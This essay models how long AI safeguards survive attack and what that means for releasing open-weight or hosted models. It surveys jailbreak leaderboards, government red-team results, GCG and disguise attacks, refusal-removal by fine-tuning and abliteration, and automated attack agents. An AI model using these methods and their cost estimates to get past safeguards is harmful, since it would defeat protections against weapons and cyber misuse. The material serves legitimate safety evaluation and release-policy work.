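For a safeguard that has held for six months, this gives a 7/19, or 37 percent, chance of lasting twelve more. Counting in weeks gives 27/79, or 34 percent, and smaller units bring the answer closer to Gott's one third. The agreement doesn't make one third more credible, because both calculations leave out what we know about similar methods.

Ord's continuous version similarly treats all break rates from zero up to some maximum as equally likely. If the maximum is two breaks every six months, the average is again one, and our method's chance of lasting another year is 38 percent. The gamma model has the same average rate but gives 26 percent, because it assumes fewer methods have rates close to zero.

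Long-run forecasts depend even more on those very low break rates. Ord shows that the Lindy effect eventually fades if every method's break rate is certain to exceed some minimum, however small. So anyone who expects an old safeguard to last much longer must believe that some methods are nearly unbreakable, and there is little evidence of that for tamper resistance.

The limited data show no clear sign either that weaker safeguards break early and leave the stronger ones. Excluding the watermarks, the table has four breaks in 30 months of combined observation up to month six, or one every 7.5 months, and two in 14 months after that, or one every seven. But the later group has only two methods, so a real decline in the break rate could easily have gone unnoticed.

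### Survival without attack teaches almost nothing

Winnowing happens only if someone attacks the methods. The durable-share model assumed that all methods had received a typical amount of attack. Suppose instead that ours received a tenth of that. Its six months on the calendar then count as 0.6 months, and e^(−0.1), or 90 percent, of methods that are not durable would still be standing. The durable share among survivors is

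0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × e^(−0.1)) = 5.5 percent

The estimate has risen from 5 percent to only 5.5 percent, compared with 12.5 percent under typical attack. If nobody has attacked the method, the estimate stays at 5 percent.

The method's chance of staying unbroken for another year depends on whether attackers' effort stays low. If they keep working at a tenth of the typical effort, the chance is 83 percent. If the release of a model that uses the method brings the effort up to the typical level, the chance is 18 percent. The method is equally sound in both cases. The 83 percent mostly reflects attackers' lack of interest, though a developer could easily mistake it for evidence of strength. Releasing a capable model with the method built in would probably attract their interest.

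No one has published a successful or failed attack on the method in our example, so its age is very weak evidence that it will last. At one break per six months of typical attack, the chance of a year without a break after release is about 18 percent. At one break per 7.3 months, it is 24 percent. About one in five is a reasonable starting estimate if release attracts a typical amount of attack.

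### Safeguards that developers repair

These models cover only the time to a first break. The operator of a hosted system can repair it after each break, so they also need to know how quickly breaks become less frequent. Software engineers have studied a similar problem for decades.

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, found that the failure rate of a large program falls roughly as one divided by the time spent testing it:

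failure rate ≈ k / t

where t is the testing so far and k is a constant that depends on the program and the tests. An engineer named Adams had already measured this pattern in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems.

A simplified argument explains the pattern. If a bug affects a fraction x of all possible tests, its chance of surviving t random tests is e^(−xt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate after those tests is therefore x · e^(−xt). Large bugs contribute little because testing has probably found them, and tiny bugs because they rarely cause a failure. The contribution peaks at 1/(e·t), for bugs with x = 1/t, so a program that started with N bugs has an expected failure rate of at most N/(e·t). A program with only one bug would improve much faster, but a large program usually has bugs of many sizes, and as testing removes one size, the next smaller size becomes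 the main source of failures.

Progress under this pattern is slow but steady. Suppose k is 6 and testers have spent 600 hours on a hosted safeguard. They now find a failure about every 100 hours. To reduce the rate to one failure every 1,000 hours, they need 6,000 hours of testing in total, during which they will find and fix about 14 more failures. Brady and colleagues cite a rule of thumb among engineers that a program needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures.

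The result assumes that the program has many bugs, that testers choose their tests at random from a fixed distribution, and that developers find and fix the cause of every failure. Hosted AI safeguards probably meet the first assumption. The second is doubtful, because attackers study the system and change their approach when something works. The third may not hold either, because a fix can block one wording of a jailbreak and leave the underlying weakness. A new version of the model can also introduce new weaknesses.

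Brady and colleagues describe how a team's tests soon stop finding many bugs, but a new tester given the same software often finds important ones quickly. Every attacker with a new idea is in effect a new tester, so an operator whose own test team has fewer successful attacks should not assume that outsiders will also struggle. This result does not help estimate how long safeguards on open-weight models will last.

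### When attacks improve

The most serious weakness shared by the constant-rate, durable-share and gamma models is the assumption that attackers will be no better next year than last year. Attackers keep the methods and software that worked before, and Nasr and colleagues already use language models to search for attacks. Better language models may make that search faster and cheaper.

Suppose the rate at which attackers break methods that are not durable starts at one every six months and doubles smoothly over the coming year. Our method's chance of lasting that year then falls from 14 to 6 percent under the constant-rate model, from 24 to 17 percent under the durable-share model, and from 26 to 16 percent under the gamma model. Gott's rule still gives one third because it doesn't account for improvements in attacks. The durable-share figure is also optimistic, since it assumes that better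 attacks never break a durable method.

Ord finds that the Lindy effect can persist even if the break rate rises over time. If the rate grows as a power of time, such as time squared, older survivors can still have longer expected futures, because their age remains strong evidence that they were robust initially. The effect disappears if the rate grows exponentially, so if attackers improved that quickly, a safeguard's long record would eventually stop being a reason to expect it to last much longer.

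Attacks can also improve in jumps. UnMarker defeated StegaStamp and Tree-Ring in the same paper, when StegaStamp was five years old and Tree-Ring was one. Their lifetimes differ because StegaStamp was published four years earlier, but the same attack ended both. The Kaplan–Meier table counts these as two separate breaks, but they are closer to one event that affected two methods. A developer should therefore check whether the six-month-old method has faced the newest attacks on similar safeguards. The months it survived before those attacks existed are poor evidence of how it will do against them.

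## How much attack a safeguard has faced, and who has reason to attack it

The forecasts so far measured a safeguard's life in months, but a safeguard fails only when somebody works on it. The monthly break rate is therefore a product:

break rate per month = attack effort per month × chance of a break per unit of effort

The effort spent attacking a safeguard depends on how many people want to defeat it and how badly. The chance that each hour of effort succeeds depends on how good the safeguard is and how skilled the attackers are. A safeguard may have a clean record because it has faced little effort or because each hour is unlikely to succeed, and the record alone doesn't show which. Suppose attackers spend 300 skilled hours a month on one method, with a 1-in-1,800 chance of breaking it in any given hour. They spend only 10 hours a month on another, where the chance is 1 in 60. Both methods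 last six months on average. If a developer then uses the second method in a popular model and the effort rises to 300 hours a month, it will last about six days on average.

### What a run of failed attacks rules out

If each attempt has the same chance p of success, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A value of p that makes this less than 5 percent is hard to reconcile with a clean record. The largest value that remains plausible is

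p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, if 100 hours of attacks have failed, we can be 95 percent confident that the chance of a break is below 3 percent per hour. That still allows a break about every 33 hours on average.

The rule also shows how much testing a forecast needs. If n hours of attack have failed and attackers will spend another E hours, the safeguard's chance of surviving those hours is at least e^(−3E/n), with the same 95 percent confidence. For that minimum to reach 50 percent, n must be about 4.3 times E, and for 90 percent, about 28 times E. A developer who expects 300 hours of attack a month would need about 15,600 hours of failed attack to claim even odds that the safeguard will last a year.

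These are worst cases, and the true chance per hour may be far lower than the bound. But a developer who relies on testing alone has to plan for the worst case that the testing has not ruled out.

### What it costs to break four leading models

The nonprofit FAR.AI has used the rule of three to put a price on safeguards. In July 2026, its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested hosted models from four developers with the same 1,500 attacks. The researchers built the attacks from 67 components, such as role play, false claims of authority and encoded text, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and forums. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who tests a system by attacking it) assembled the other 500.

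The team tested each attack on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first tried every attack on eight requests per subject, then tried 24 more requests with the attacks that had worked at least half the time. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it finally succeeded on at least 75 percent of all 72 requests in a subject.

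| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The last two costs come from the rule of three. The usual calculation divides attacks by successes, which is impossible when there are no successes. Timm and colleagues therefore divide by three, the largest number of successes that is still plausible when testing finds none. The $14,200 is a minimum that depends largely on the amount of testing. If the team had tried twice as many attacks and still found nothing, the minimum would have roughly doubled for the same models. In biology, the team found no universal jailbreak in Grok or Gemini either, so all four models have the same minimum there.

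The dollar amounts also depend on the method. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24. A stricter estimate in the full report, which accounts for near-duplicate attacks and the cost of checking that an attack is reliable, is $206. Both estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts because it stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

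Grading errors could have hidden some successful jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues used automated graders, which missed 23.6 percent of the successful jailbreaks that people had identified in a sample of answers. If the graders missed successes evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to be graded as reaching the 75 percent mark. This probably lowered the counts for Grok and Gemini. It matters less for Anthropic and OpenAI, because people also checked 200 answers from their earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and confirmed no successful jailbreaks.

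### Kinds of attack that nobody tried

None of 1,000 random attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of such attacks that work on these models is probably below 0.3 percent. But the components can form more than 100 million different attacks, so as many as 300,000 working ones could exist.

The bound also covers only attacks drawn in the same way. Against Grok, 6.3 percent of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. Against Gemini, the shares were 1.8 and 46 percent. The expert used the same components and hadn't tailored the attacks to either model, so experience in choosing components was enough to produce these differences. A limit calculated from random attempts would have badly understated what an expert could do.

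A more accurate formula adds up the different kinds of attack:

break rate = sum, over every kind of attack, of (effort on that kind × chance of a break per unit of that effort)

A test can bound an attack's chance of success only for the kinds of attack it includes. For a kind nobody tried, n is zero and 3/n sets no bound. A thousand failed fine-tuning attacks, for example, would leave open whether editing the weights directly works. Kuo and colleagues found such a gap in SEAM.

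FAR.AI's largest omission was attacks that adjust themselves to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues excluded these attacks because they cost too much to run at that scale, but acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The two clean results therefore provide little evidence about the attacks most likely to break those models.

### Two verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol

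The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, had already broken GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that passed FAR.AI's test. AISI attacked the model in several rounds before its launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

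| Testers | When | What they could see | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated search | Before launch | The developer's own access | Over 700,000 GPU-hours | Best attack solved 10 percent of test tasks, then 0 after fixes |
| Four private teams | From June 3, for more than a month | The safety monitor's reasoning and live filter results | Unpublished | OpenAI fixed what they found |
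| AISI | Before launch, in several rounds | The same, plus the exact wording of the policy | Often hours per jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| FAR.AI | Week of July 13 | Answers only | 1,500 prepared attacks | No universal jailbreak |

The results are compatible. AISI's testers could see which filter had stopped an attempt and read the monitor's reasoning about it, so they learned from each failure. FAR.AI's testers saw only the answers and didn't adapt their attacks to them. They also tested later, after OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, though AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

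The same thing had happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes an AISI jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the week of June 29.

For a hosted model, FAR.AI's access is closer to an ordinary criminal's, while AISI's tests show what might happen if an attacker learned how the safeguards work. For the six-month-old method in our example, only tests with full access count as evidence.

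A large number of GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) can be misleading, as OpenAI's search shows. Its 700,000 GPU-hours would take a single processor about 80 years, yet AISI's testers, who had good information about the defenses, often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak. Nobody knows how to convert GPU-hours into hours of human work, so a developer can't add the two into one total and apply the rule of three to it.

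### From ten minutes to seven hours

Hours of skilled work are the most intuitive measure of an attacker's effort. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, the area developers defend most heavily.

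This fortyfold increase is real progress, but only in part of the field. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads AISI's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biology and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different developers took between 30 minutes and five hours to break. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

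More capable models weren't much harder to break in a public competition that AISI helped run. Scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in models' resistance to attack. AISI attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to the money and work developers put into them, which would also explain why the improvement varies so much by subject.

The seven-hour figure also comes from a single observation. If the chance of success per hour is constant, one success after seven hours gives a 90 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 136 hours for the average time to success. The figure excludes the years the team spent developing its skills, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

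Even so, the number implies that the outcome depends strongly on who attacks. At one break per seven hours, attackers of this quality working 300 hours a month would break the safeguard about 43 times a month. The safeguard would stop almost none of these attackers, but it would stop most people with only a passing interest, who might give up after an hour.

*Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, describes filters trained to recognize dangerous requests and answers. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version, for rewards of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, similar attackers would probably have found fewer than one per 1,000 hours on average.

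In February 2025 Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for a week. It reported that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and that four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Applied to the earlier 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, the rule of three allowed for up to three or four in that time, so one was within the bound. Treating those 3,000 hours as proof that the safeguard could not be broken would have been a mistake.

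The first version lasted two months and the second less than a week, although attackers spent a similar number of hours on each. This shows that calendar time is a poor measure of how much attack a safeguard has faced. The comparison is imperfect because the first version also refused many harmless requests, which made it harder to attack.

### Measuring attacks by computing

Some attacks run automatically, so researchers can measure the effort in computing. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object to the usual practice of counting attempts, because one attempt can take many times as much computing as another. They count the arithmetic operations in every step of an attack, including those of any model that helps write or judge the prompts. Running a model once takes approximately

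operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

They add up these computing operations and plot how the share of harmful requests that succeed changes with the total. One useful summary is the average amount of computing at which half the requests succeed.

The team tested three kinds of attack on ten open-weight models. The one that needs the least compute wraps a request in one of eight ready-made disguises. The second uses another language model to rewrite the request after each refusal. The third is GCG, a method of searching for strings of text, which earlier tests had used on RMU. The table gives compute in trillions of operations and covers only the Qwen2.5 family of models.

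| Model size | Cost of 50 percent success with ready-made disguises | Cost of 50 percent success with GCG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 20.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 399.7 |

The largest model is 20 times as hard to break as the smallest with GCG, but less than three times as hard with an easier attack. The easier attack still succeeds against the largest model within ten attempts on 94 percent of requests. A rational attacker will use it, so making GCG harder gives little protection in practice.

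Improving a model's resistance to one attack can also weaken it against another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter model with a version trained to be safer. Safety training slightly increased the computation needed for the ready-made disguises to succeed. But GCG, which never reached 50 percent success on the original model within ten steps, reached it on the safety-trained version after 189 trillion operations. The team suggests this happened because the safety training used natural-sounding prompts, which GCG's strings don't resemble. A developer who tested only with disguises would have recorded an improvement and missed the new weakness to GCG.

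These attacks take very little compute. A full GCG run against 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. Inventing GCG took far more effort, which the count leaves out. The study also covers only small models, at most ten attempts per request, and no attacks designed around a particular defense. Its method is useful for comparing known attacks, but it cannot show how long people will take to think of the next one.

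The same limit applies to forecasts of how many tries an attack will need. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes using a small test to estimate how many attempts an attack would need to succeed on, say, 90 percent of harmful requests. This is better than reporting the success rate of a single attempt, because two attacks that look equally weak on the first try can improve at very different rates when repeated. But the method extrapolates from an attack that somebody already has.

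### Machines that look for attacks

AI systems are starting to invent some of the attacks. In 2025 Carlini and four colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench*, which tests whether language models can break published image defenses on their own. Their best agent broke 75 percent of simplified defenses written as exercises for students, but only 13 percent of the defenses in real research code. Real code is messier, which gave defenses some protection from automated attack at the time.

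Developers now use such systems routinely. OpenAI trained one, GPT-Red, by having it repeatedly attack other models and rewarding it when it succeeded, and describes it as especially strong at prompt injection. AISI's red team also automates part of its work. The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four experts who, after a chatbot refused them, used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax.

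A recent AISI test involved network security rather than an AI safeguard. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would get through. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

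| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The figures are from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which also lists reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Breaking into a network also takes different skills from defeating tamper resistance. But AISI described the models as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, which is much of what a person does to break a new defense.

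If these abilities carry over to AI safeguards, both parts of the break rate will rise. Each hour of attack will be more likely to succeed, just as GPT-6 Astra solved a problem that GPT-5.6 Sol could not. Attackers will also be able to afford many more hours, since the median GPT-6.2 run cost about $11 an hour, far less than a human expert. Obscure methods have so far been protected because few skilled people had time to examine them. That protection may not last, because one curious person could have a machine work through every unbroken method in the literature.

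Zero Energy also shows that expert forecasts can be badly wrong. The people who built it knew the network and had tested many models, yet they badly misjudged how long it would last. Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks better supporting software, bigger budgets or human guidance could further improve the models' results.

### Who would bother

How much effort people put into breaking a safeguard depends on what they can gain from it. Their motives also affect whether they tell anyone when they succeed.

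| Attacker | What a break is worth | Would the public hear of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | A publication, especially if the defense is well known | Usually |
| Government testers | Evidence for officials and developers | Often only in outline |
| Bounty hunters | A prize and a reputation | Only if the rules allow it |
| Hobbyists | An open model that answers anything | Usually, because they share the result |
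| Criminals | Help with fraud, hacking or violence | Rarely |
| States | Espionage, sabotage or weapons research | Almost never |

Researchers supply nearly all the public breaks in the record so far. They choose targets that other researchers know, so a method that few people cite may go a long time before anyone attacks it. With hosted models, they also face confidentiality agreements that stop them from publishing what they find and usage policies that forbid testing, as Barton-Cooper describes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Promises not to sue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Some breaks therefore stay out of the public record even when the people who found them want to publish.

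Government testers have money and skill but few people. The Indian Express puts AISI's staff at roughly 100 and its funding at £360 million, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year. These testers concentrate on the leading models, so they are unlikely to notice a six-month-old academic method before a major developer adopts it.

Prizes can draw many people to attack a safeguard. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviors, or about one for every 29 attempts. Many of those attempts probably came from beginners, so the rate reflects the skill of the whole group more than what the best attackers could do.

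An unclaimed bounty is also evidence that a safeguard is hard to break, but the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the bounty. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards. Someone who values their time at $200 an hour would try for such a prize only if they expected to win within about 125 hours. If nobody claims it, such people either tried and failed or expected the work to take longer. An attacker who stands to gain millions has reason to keep working well past that point. For comparison, in 2019 the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner.

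### Hobbyists and game crackers

Hobbyists matter most for open-weight models. Many want a model that never refuses, and they often post modified copies of popular models within days of release. These copies are now ordinary tools. FAR.AI, for example, used a jailbroken copy of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

But hobbyists mostly attack safeguards that block something they want. Someone who wants a model to write violent fiction doesn't need it to know virology. If a safeguard blocks only narrow knowledge about pathogens, most hobbyists will never notice it, and it could remain unbroken for years in a model that thousands of people have otherwise modified. If it also makes ordinary refusals harder to remove, they will start attacking it at once. The developer in our example should therefore ask what else the method prevents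 users from doing.

Video game publishers use a system called Denuvo to stop people from running copies they haven't paid for, and many people want it broken. In 2016 it protected *Rise of the Tomb Raider* for about six months, but in January 2017 crackers defeated it in *Resident Evil 7* within five days. Both games were popular, and the crackers had become much better at breaking this kind of protection in between. Crackers compete for credit, so they announce their successes immediately. A safeguard on a popular open-weight model might attract similar attention if it blocks something that many users want.

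### Criminals, states and secret flaws

Criminals usually need only one method that works, and they have no reason to choose a difficult target. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that someone refused by one model will try another. As long as a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $58 to find, few criminals will spend $14,000 looking for one in Claude Fable 5. The stronger safeguard has therefore stayed unbroken partly because its competitors are weaker. If the weaker developers improve, or if the stronger model can do something valuable that the others can't, attackers will move to it, and its clean record will be a worse guide to how long it will last.

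Similarly, an attacker who wants help with a pathogen will ignore a tamper-resistant open-weight model as long as an equally capable unprotected one is available. The six-month-old method could remain unbroken for that reason alone. It would face serious attack only once it protected the most capable downloadable model, which is when its failure would do the most harm.

States can spend far more than anyone else on finding attacks, and they have good reason to keep what they find secret. The best evidence on how long such secrets last comes from ordinary software. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, examined more than 200 attacks that used flaws unknown to the software's makers. These attacks remained usable for 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and a quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, other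 people independently found about 6 percent of the flaws in a given stockpile.

A safeguard could therefore have a clean public record for years after somebody learned to defeat it. The software figures probably don't apply exactly to AI safeguards. Developers of hosted models change their safeguards often, and an update can disable a secret jailbreak by accident. Nobody can repair weights that have been downloaded, so an attacker has less need of secrecy there, but still has nothing to gain from publishing.

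### The untested watermark

Watermarks are the clearest case of a safeguard that lasts because nobody has a reason to attack it. Users gain nothing by removing a watermark that no school, employer or website checks for. Suppose a capable person would need an average of 40 hours to find a way to remove a particular watermark. If people spend a total of one hour a month trying, it will last more than three years on average. If websites then begin to label or block marked images, and people start spending 200 hours a month, it will last an average of six days. Lack of motive may also explain why StegaStamp has gone unbroken for five years.

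The 2024 NeurIPS contest created an otherwise missing motive for removing watermarks, and the winning team removed nearly all of them. A watermark's designers can learn more from such a contest than from years of ordinary use. Keeping a detector secret, as SynthID does, slows honest testers as well as forgers, so there is less evidence that the watermark works.

For the six-month-old method, the developer needs a record of who spent time attacking it, for how many hours, with what access, and with which kinds of attack. Outsiders have so far contributed no known hours. Suppose the designers tested it for 200 hours without a break. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be up to 1.5 breaks per 100 hours, and that limit covers only the kinds of attack they tried. If release brought 100 hours of skilled attack a month, the method might last as little as 20 days on average. To claim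 even odds of lasting a year at that rate of attack, the developer would need about 5,200 hours of failed attacks by people at least as capable as future attackers.

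## Deciding whether to release a model that relies on the safeguard

A safeguard has to hold only until its failure would make little difference. This period, its required lifetime, may be shorter than a year and varies from one release to another. It ends when people can get an equally capable model without the safeguard or when society has prepared for what such a model can do, whichever comes first.

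### How long the safeguard has to hold

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been clearly better than the best open-weight model available that day.

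Open-weight models usually come with some refusal training, but users can remove it so easily that a new model soon counts as unprotected. Four months is therefore a reasonable first guess at the safeguard's required lifetime when a developer wants to publish a model as capable as the best hosted ones. If equally capable open-weight models already exist, the required lifetime is zero.

The true lag may be longer. Under a stricter test of when one model has caught up with another, Epoch's figure rises to six months. Epoch also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and that companies sometimes hold back their best closed models.

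The general lag between open and closed models may also be wrong for a particular danger, because the index averages many skills and an attacker may need only one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. CAISI, the American government's AI testing body, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. The gap in cyber skills was six to seven months by October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

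AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, so a developer worried about biology needs a separate estimate. The lag between closed and open-weight models may also change. Two closed models showed unusually large gains in hacking ability in April 2026, and AISI does not claim to know whether open-weight models will match them as quickly as they matched earlier ones.

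The release can itself shorten the lag before an unprotected equivalent is available. If this developer is the first to publish weights at a new level of ability and the safeguard fails after a month, the lag is one month instead of four.

Society may also need more time than the lag allows, or less. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available an adaptation buffer. Governments and companies can use it to strengthen computer networks, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly recommend reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, since restricting access gets harder as more developers can build advanced models.

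Some of this preparation is slow. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a newer version of the same open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A developer who expects society to be ready by some date should be able to name the steps people will have completed by then.

### One method, two releases

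We can now apply the durable-share model from the earlier forecasts, in which 5 percent of methods never break and the rest break at an average of one every six months. If the six-month-old method has faced a typical amount of attack, its chance of holding for t more months is

0.125 + 0.875 × e^(−t/6)

If nobody has attacked the safeguard, as the record suggests, the two shares are 0.05 and 0.95. The table's last column gives the average time from a break to the end of the required lifetime, counting cases without a break as zero.

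| Required lifetime | Chance of holding after six months of typical attack | Chance of holding if nobody has attacked it | Average time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 57% | 54% | 1 month |
| 7 months | 40% | 35% | 3 months |
| 12 months | 24% | 18% | 6 months |
| 24 months | 14% | 7% | 16 to 17 months |

Suppose the developer has two models to publish. One is good at finding software flaws, and comparable open-weight models will probably appear in four months. The other is unusually good at biology, no other open-weight developer is close to matching it, and health agencies need two years to prepare. The method might be good enough for releasing the first model, because that model would be exposed for only about a month on average, but it would be a poor basis for releasing the second.

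Even for the first model, there is a 43 percent chance that the safeguard fails too early. The developer should accept that risk only if a few months of misuse would do limited damage. The figures in the table apply only if release brings no more than a typical amount of attack. If it brings twice as much, the chance that the safeguard lasts long enough falls from 57 percent to 36 percent.

### Open weights and hosting over two years

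Hosting the model gives the developer a chance to repair the safeguard after it fails. In a hypothetical 24-month comparison, attackers break the open-weight model's safeguard at the end of month 4. They break the hosted model's safeguard four times a year, and its operator repairs each break within ten days.

The open-weight model is then exposed for the remaining 20 months, or about 600 days. The hosted model is exposed for 80 days (8 breaks × 10 days each), even though attackers broke it eight times as often.

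The 80 days include only breaks that the operator notices immediately. In general,

days exposed = number of breaks × (average days to notice + average days to repair)

If one of the eight breaks goes unnoticed for six months, the hosted model's total exposure rises to about 260 days. If noticing and repairing a break takes 76 days on average, the hosted model is exposed for as long as the open-weight one. Secret breaks add less to the open-weight total, because a break before month 4 could add at most four months. An operator who wants the benefit of hosting therefore has to look for breaks as well as repair them.

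A day of exposure may also matter less on a hosted system than with open weights. The operator of a hosted system can monitor accounts and close them, and a project that takes months may not fit into ten-day openings. Anyone with open weights can work privately for as long as they like. They can also download the model on the first day and wait for somebody else to break the safeguard.

Hosting has a smaller advantage when the required lifetime is short. Over four months, the hosted model in this example would be exposed for about 13 days on average. Under the durable-share model, the open-weight model would be exposed for an average of about a month over the same period, and 16 months or more over two years.

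### Assuming that the safeguard is already gone

A developer can avoid forecasting the safeguard's lifetime by testing what the model could do without it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss. The researchers trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking.

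The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialized data and spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired behavior, to make the model comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model still performed as well as before on general tests. They then trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser and, separately, to solve 264 practice hacking challenges.

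The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model. It did worse than o3 at hacking, and neither model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

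Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open-weight models, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The decision did not depend on the model continuing to refuse harmful requests. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, which suggests that an attacker with a much smaller budget could get much of the same benefit.

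The results might still understate the worst case. The training sets were fairly small, the supporting software was simple, and the team did not try putting back the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Better training techniques could also draw more capability from the same weights years later. But the study also made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to rival open-weight models, because the team did not give those models the same harmful training.

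A comparison with existing models can also mislead if every developer uses it. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the series moves steadily toward a severe risk. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as the amount it adds. The same objection applies to basing the safeguard's required lifetime on the lag, because doing so assumes a danger matters less once others have created it too.

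Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a cheaper test. Their software removes a model's refusals in two ways, by fine-tuning and by abliteration, and then estimates

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous topics × share of dangerous requests answered

The accuracy comes from WMDP, the test used in the unlearning studies. The safety gap is the difference between this product before and after the safeguard is removed.

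They tried the toolkit on Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests, but the altered ones complied with up to 95 percent. Accuracy on biology questions rose with model size, from about 55 to 85 percent, and removing the refusals barely changed it. When accuracy was multiplied by compliance, most models with refusals in place scored below 0.05, whatever their size. A model with 85 percent accuracy and 95 percent compliance would score 0.81.

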